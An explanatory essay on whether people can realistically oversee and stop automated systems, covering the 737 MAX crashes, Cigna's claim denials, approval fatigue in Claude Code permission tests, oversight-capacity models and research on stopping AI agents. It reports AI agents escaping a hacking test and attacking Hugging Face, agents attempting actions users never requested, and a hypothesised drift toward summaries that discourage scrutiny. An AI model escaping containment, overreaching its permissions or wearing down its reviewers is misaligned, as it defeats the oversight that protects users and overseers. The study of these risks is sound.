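Designers of a system that relies on human intervention have to estimate how quickly people will react. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

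Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it immediately. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee found that Boeing had withheld test data in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that the four-second assumption nevertheless followed accepted certification standards. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

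*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why pilots on a real flight might respond more slowly than Boeing expected. In Boeing's simulator tests, the stabiliser moved without the other symptoms of a faulty sensor. On the actual flights, the bad sensor reading that moved the stabiliser also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had in effect measured how quickly pilots respond to a clear problem, without including the time they need to identify a confusing one.

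Some crews had enough time to intervene. On the aircraft's last flight before the Lion Air crash, different pilots faced the same fault. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was adjusting itself. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor, and the crew flew on to their destination using the manual controls. On the flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

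The Ethiopian Airlines pilots also appear to have cut the power, but the stabiliser was already badly out of position, and cutting the power did not move it back. The manual wheel was hard to turn against the force of the air, according to Aviation Week, and the crew switched the motor back on to raise the nose. MCAS then pushed it down again. Stopping a process does not undo what it has already done, so if the resulting state is dangerous, people also need time to recover from it.

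The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US aviation regulator. It said that manufacturers that assume pilots will act immediately should have to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the regulator should develop better methods for checking such assumptions. It also wanted cockpit tools that show pilots which action is most urgent, which would reduce the time they need to understand the problem.

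### Workload: Cigna's claim reviews

An organisation can leave people too little time to intervene even when the process isn't urgent. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. It compares each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and Cigna's doctors then sign off on refusing payment for the mismatches. According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled, which were not quotas but gave them no encouragement to slow down.

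Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Patients are suing the company in California. In the case's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

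When Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. On that basis, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" did not keep that promise. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. But he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims because the evidence indicated that PxDx had not handled their cases.

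By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The two sides therefore still dispute how long Cigna's doctors spend on each claim.

The history of PxDx also complicates the compression premise. An ordinary denial needed a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests without looking at the claims. Automation made those claims cheap to refuse, but it did not cut short a careful review, because Cigna had not been reviewing them. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to the PxDx list after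 estimating that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The cost of review had protected patients by accident, much as slow paper files had protected claimants in the old benefits office.

### What clearer displays can do

Staff at Knight and the pilots of the 737 MAX lost much of their time trying to understand what was happening, so better displays should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies that tested this with an AI agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had a large effect. Participants found errors faster with a redesigned display. Checking remained difficult, partly because agents built assumptions into their work and partly because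 users changed their minds about what a correct answer was as they worked.

Faster reading is useful, but it would not let the reviewer in the benefits office get through every file. If a better screen cut the time per file from six minutes to two, the reviewer could read 240 of the 400 files, leaving 160 unread. If the office then flagged 800 cases a day because each review took less time, 560 would go unread, more than before the improvement.

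A clearer display also doesn't slow the machine down. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, including when several of them interact. Mitchell and colleagues similarly observe that watching an agent in real time can catch mistakes early, but that users often can't keep up. Requiring approval before each step gives people time to catch up but makes approval fatigue more likely.

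*Regulating AI Agents* notes that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. A company that bought an agent to save time has little incentive to make it pause for a reviewer.

### Making the window longer

Speed matters less if a machine's output has no immediate effect. A program could draft 10,000 letters in a second without harming anyone, as long as it did not send them. Designers can use queues, drafts, simulations and rollback to give people more time. Where any of these works, it weakens the case that automation leaves people less time to intervene.

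A *queue* holds an action for a set time before carrying it out. This helps when waiting does little harm and the reviewers can keep up on average, since a caseworker can then clear Monday's rush on Tuesday. It does not help when cases always arrive faster than the reviewers can read them. With 400 new files a day and time for 80, the benefits office would have 1,600 unread files after five days and would have to stop sending letters, hire more people or let the unread cases through. A queue that releases cases automatically at the end of the week gives each claimant a window of several days, but the reviewer still has only 72 seconds for each file.

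A *draft* separates preparing an action from committing to it, so the person can check the result before it takes effect. This works when the draft contains what the person needs to judge it. Someone reviewing a debt letter that shows only the total owed could not tell that the program had averaged the claimant's income. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a reviewer needs evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome, as well as time.

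A *simulation* lets people find a problem before the real process starts. The benefits office could run a new rule on last year's cases and compare the debts it calculates with those caseworkers confirmed by hand. But a simulation reveals only the problems its designers included. Boeing simulated an unwanted MCAS movement without the alarms that would accompany a faulty sensor, so its safety assessment was too optimistic.

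*Rollback* restores an earlier state after an action. It works well for changes inside a system that keeps complete records, such as an edit to a document or a deleted file with a backup. It becomes harder once other people have relied on the change. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but only at the prices other traders would pay, and those traders had meanwhile made their own trades at prices distorted by the error. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollback might not be effective for agents, and that some consequential actions may be impossible to undo.

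An effect is *reversible* if someone can restore what mattered about the earlier situation before further harm follows. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. A refund reverses a wrongful deduction of $200 if the claimant has savings. If the deduction causes the claimant to miss the rent and lose their home, a refund three months later does not restore the home. Some effects are irreversible from the start, such as a death or the disclosure of a secret. A person can prevent these only before the system acts, and a system that acts without waiting leaves no later chance to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest limiting a system's permissions to preserve chances to intervene.

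Even a reversible decision stands until someone reverses it. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had taken for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previous record of one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid, according to ProPublica. In an internal document, Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was right for the 300,000 denials in those two months of 2022, about 285,000 of them went unchallenged, whether or not they were correct.

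## Why people approve without checking

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad request. The usability premise is that people who still have a chance to intervene often lack the attention, knowledge or authority to do so. An organisation can grant authority by changing its rules, but even people who want to do the job well can lose attention or lack knowledge. Psychologists identified most of the reasons for these failures by studying pilots and plant operators, decades before anyone supervised an AI agent.

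### What watching a machine does to people

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, but they still expect the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The skill needed to take over also fades without practice, so an operator who once ran a plant by hand but has spent years watching a computer run it may be close to a beginner when the computer fails. As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the failures they face are probably more unusual because the computer handles the ordinary ones.

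Operators who control a process by hand keep track of its state because each decision depends on it. Researchers later called this *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on and understanding what it implies. People who only watch tend to lose it. When an alarm sounds, they must first work out what the machine has been doing, which uses up part of the time they have to intervene.

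*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People use an aid that is usually right as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments, which were always right. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

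*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny that comes with repeated requests for approval. Part of it is tiredness, which sleep will cure, and part of it is habit. If the last 200 requests were harmless, a person learns to expect that the next one will be too, and may approve it without much thought even when well rested.

These failures can look the same from outside because each ends in the same letter. A caseworker in the benefits office shows automation bias by approving a debt because the program gave it a high score, even though a payslip in the file contradicts it. A caseworker who has stopped opening the files has approval fatigue, and one who opens them but has forgotten how to work out a fortnightly income has lost the skill that Bainbridge worried about.

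### One dangerous command

AI coding agents ask for approval so often that researchers can measure how people respond. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people check these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

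The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column covers the 116 commands that got past the automated check. The testers refused six of them, or about 5 per cent. Having these testers review every command the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89 per cent to just under 90.

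The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain this fall, although the people who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved most of the dangerous commands early in a session.

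One likely reason is that many prompts tell people very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

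But clearer wording may not be enough. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which the agent tried to do things its user had not requested. Each prompt described the proposed action and did not recommend approving it. According to Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people still explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

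Anthropic's test has limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully, but people also usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The comparison counts only the dangerous commands that each side caught, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the automated check the default for many users, which it did a week later. The programmer Simon Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of other claims in the announcement, accepted this one. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent.

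Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve without checking, though less clearly. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39 per cent of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents one before starting work. Users evidently do read some requests. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two figures don't measure vigilance against the same kind of problem.

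Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The survey can't show why, and its sample was not representative, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the danger will make them check.

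### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

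Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action beforehand. The later experiment supports this in one respect, because if people catch only about one in seven dangerous commands when asked to approve them, users lose little protection by giving up approvals.

The interruptions may not replace that protection. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Other people stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent damage, although some of the corrections may have done so. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks,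 which need more human input. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action at the prompt. The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Users can also interrupt too late, because an agent can delete a database while they are looking at another window. Software development still suits the on-the-loop approach, because developers can test and compare results before release. Anthropic expects the shift to this approach to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

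People were also less involved in more complex tasks. When agents worked through the interface Anthropic sells to other developers, 87 per cent of their actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds. Researchers could test Anthropic's interpretation directly by planting dangerous commands in auto-approved sessions and counting how many the users stopped in time.

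### Officials who disagree with the machine

Answering a permission prompt interrupts a developer's work, whereas judging an applicant's case is itself the work of an official or banker who considers algorithmic advice. Experiments on such officials and bankers have mostly not found that they trust the advice blindly.

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments they had run in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. Participants in the second experiment also followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether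 the advice came from a person or an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

Their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. All three experiments tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to experts, so a person who accepts both without checking would show no automation bias by this measure.

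Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found a pattern similar to selective adherence among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. One group decided alone. Another received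 advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow the AI's advice very often, and they followed both kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

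The AI still influenced whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. Their oversight did not prevent the discrimination, even though they could overrule the AI, had only a dozen decisions to make and had been explicitly warned. Some may have followed the generic AI to earn more, as it was the more accurate of the two. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Ben Green's critique of laws that rely on human oversight draws on evidence of this kind.

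The results for professionals and testers can be reconciled because their tasks differed. A professional who makes 12 choices has no time to develop approval fatigue, and each choice plainly matters. The testers saw dozens of harmless requests and weren't looking for anything in particular. A caseworker with 400 debts to approve in a day is more like the testers. The usability premise is therefore strongest for frequent, dull approvals that rarely turn out to matter. People who do pay attention to each case often overrule the machine, but partly because of their own prejudices.

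### When more checking makes a system less safe

If attention runs out, asking a person to check one more thing has a cost. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this cost for AI agents. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the probability of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the number of requests *ℓ* that the reviewer has already handled:

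*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but their reliability falls to 60 per cent after 45 requests and to its minimum of 20 per cent after 65.

Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. If the guard sends too few to the reviewer, it lets dangerous ones run by itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. The best threshold lies between these extremes:

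| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a person who checks everything lets through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions, while leaving about a third of all actions unchecked lets through only 42 per cent. Similarly, if a manager in the benefits office required a signature for every five-dollar debt, the caseworker might have less attention left for a debt that could lead to someone losing their home.

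Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation and that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The model also has no breaks, and its reviewer starts out perfect, which is far too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers started with a refusal rate of about 17 per cent. But that rate fell by more than two-thirds over the session, which suggests that attention can decline fast enough for the effect to matter. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in ordinary use are harmless, so an extra request there is even more likely to waste the reviewer's attention. The argument depends on the guard's scores being informative, because a guard that could not tell dangerous actions from safe ones would have no good way of choosing which to leave unchecked.

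### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing agents also does damage that lasts longer than fatigue. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent no longer does the underlying work, so they get less practice at the skills they need to judge it. They also lose situation awareness, because they see the agent's steps without having chosen them. As the agent improves, they have to engage with what it does less often. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to AI agents, except that the user of an agent is usually trying to finish a task of their own while supervising.

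Some of the best evidence for the loss of skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, but it is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that students who used coding agents completed tasks better at first but understood the code less well.

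Evidence like this concerns people who use AI, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who oversee AI. The extension is plausible for users of coding agents, who do both, but less so for a supervisor who still does some cases by hand. Anthropic's usage study also gives some reason to doubt it, because people interrupted the agent more, which would be unlikely if they had lost the ability to oversee it. They may have become better at noticing when Claude Code goes wrong even as they became worse at writing the code themselves.

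Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, which means following a plan of many steps as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers could make the agents themselves harder to oversee, though they have not observed this happening. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in further training. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, including doubtful plans they would reject if alert. An agent trained on those approvals would learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, making the next reviewer less likely to look closely. This could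 happen without any developer wanting careless users, if developers count approvals without checking whether anyone read the request.

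## What it takes to stop a running system

*Interruption* means halting or pausing a process that is already running. For example, a caseworker who approves a mistaken debt may still be able to stop the process before the office deducts any money.

### Pausing, redirecting, halting, reversing and withdrawing

Suppose a caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office discovers that tonight's debt letters rely on the wrong year's tax records. *Pausing* the mailing holds the letters in a queue, so they can go out tomorrow if the caseworker is wrong. *Redirecting* the program leaves it running but changes what it does, for example by sending the affected files to a caseworker instead of the printer. *Halting* it ends tonight's run, and the office must start a new one if it still wants to send the letters. *Reversing* it undoes what the program has already done, for example by cancelling debts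 from last night's letters. *Withdrawing* the program from service also prevents future runs, as the Australian government did when it stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt. Only pausing and halting are interruptions in the strict sense, and neither recalls letters that have already gone out.

For AI agents, *interruptibility* usually means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent is doing at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so. Under current guidance, developers should build the stop mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning and offer milder options than shutdown, such as slowing the agent's requests or cutting off its access to sensitive files. The organisations that deploy the agent decide how serious a problem must be to justify each option, and whoever controls the computers it runs on is responsible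 for undoing its effects.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why a stop mechanism can work from outside the model. A language model only produces output. If that output is a request to send an email, a separate program with access to the account has to send it. This program is conventional software, so someone can stop it by revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. That would work even on an agent that did not accept being stopped, provided the agent could not get around the block.

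### Four questions about a stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the term "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests that the only problem is to build a reliable button. People also need rules about when and by whom the button may be used. Perez therefore asks four questions about any stop:

1. **Technical affordances.** What can people stop, at which point, how quickly and at what risk?
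2. **Interruption authority.** Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
3. **Epistemic triggers.** What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. **Epistemic standing.** Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest a stop?

What it takes to stop a running system differs across four kinds of system. Each kind adds a difficulty that the one before it lacks, but Perez does not rank them strictly, since a railway is not always harder to stop than a chemical plant.

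| | What people can stop | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The plant, in a set order | Qualified operators and regulators | Readings beyond a set limit | Trained operators' and officials' |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act on it | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
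| AI agent | Parts of the system, at several sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

Even on an escalator, a working stop button does not guarantee that someone will use it in time. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. He was caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

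The riders had the authority and plenty of time to press the button, and they needed no training to see the danger. After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed a stop button within about two minutes. One rescue is not enough to show that the campaign worked, but it is what we would expect if the earlier riders hadn't thought of the button. Training does not solve the problem either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

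Pressing an escalator's stop button is usually safe, but suddenly stopping a chemical plant can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. This takes expertise, so US law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, who may not be the first to see the danger. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the operator in charge of the unit can order one. Operators also have to interpret their instruments correctly. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The pressure came from a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

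A stopped train is an obstacle for the train behind it. In 1898 the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the first signal box he reached, if that came sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. The next train's wheels set off the charges, and its driver had to stop. If he then saw no other signal, he had to treat the absence of one as a danger signal.

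Passengers can now raise an alarm themselves. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so that the train can continue to a platform where people can get out safely. This works only if passengers know that somebody has heard them. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

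An AI agent can combine all these difficulties. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's provider stops it from producing output, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power does not recall messages the agent has sent, and it may destroy logs that investigators need. An agent, unlike a train, may also work against attempts to stop it.

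In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities onto the open internet, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but had no way to shut them down.

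### What happened in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. Perez set rules for resolving their disagreements and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers usually stopped it. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32 of these stops.

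These figures do not show how often someone intervened in time, because the 241 stops include late ones. One is a court order that set aside a Robodebt debt in November 2019, after the government had stopped raising debts by averaging. Another is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. It is also hard to decide what counts as a stop. Perez counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. But the study records no stop for a shopping mall that took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child, on the grounds that the harm was already complete.

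In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. Perez classified the gap as legal if the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and as technical if the means did not yet exist.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share that were legal |
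|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The overall legal share depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, because the main things missing were a duty to take the content down and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80 to about 41 per cent. The result for physical harm depends less on this rule, although 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, rather than moving machines.

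Stops were more common when systems were more autonomous. They occurred in 18 per cent of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23 per cent with systems that assisted a human decision, and 32 per cent with agents. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm, but Perez cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether such machines are more dangerous. The pattern is compatible with the compression premise, because a regulator can ban a robotaxi for months even if nobody had time to prevent its last collision. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but missing for an agent, the gap was technical.

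The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported, so the true share of stops may be higher. The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60 per cent. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases in which the labels matched and changed the classification in five. The labels for autonomy were among the least reliable.

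Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation, including the EU AI Act, which requires a stop button for high-risk systems. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or its use. None of the forty covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on, and none specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart.

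### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had an AI product stopped without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

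The order was intended to stop access for only some users, but Anthropic withdrew it for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

It was also unclear whether the government had the authority to order it. The Commerce Department used export-control law, although in an executive order signed a week earlier the president had declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review blog essay expresses doubt that export-control law covers access to a model at all.

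The public evidence for the order was thin. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that it knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government disclosed no specific finding that outsiders could check. According to a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, a security researcher who had reviewed the findings thought they showed ordinary defensive work.

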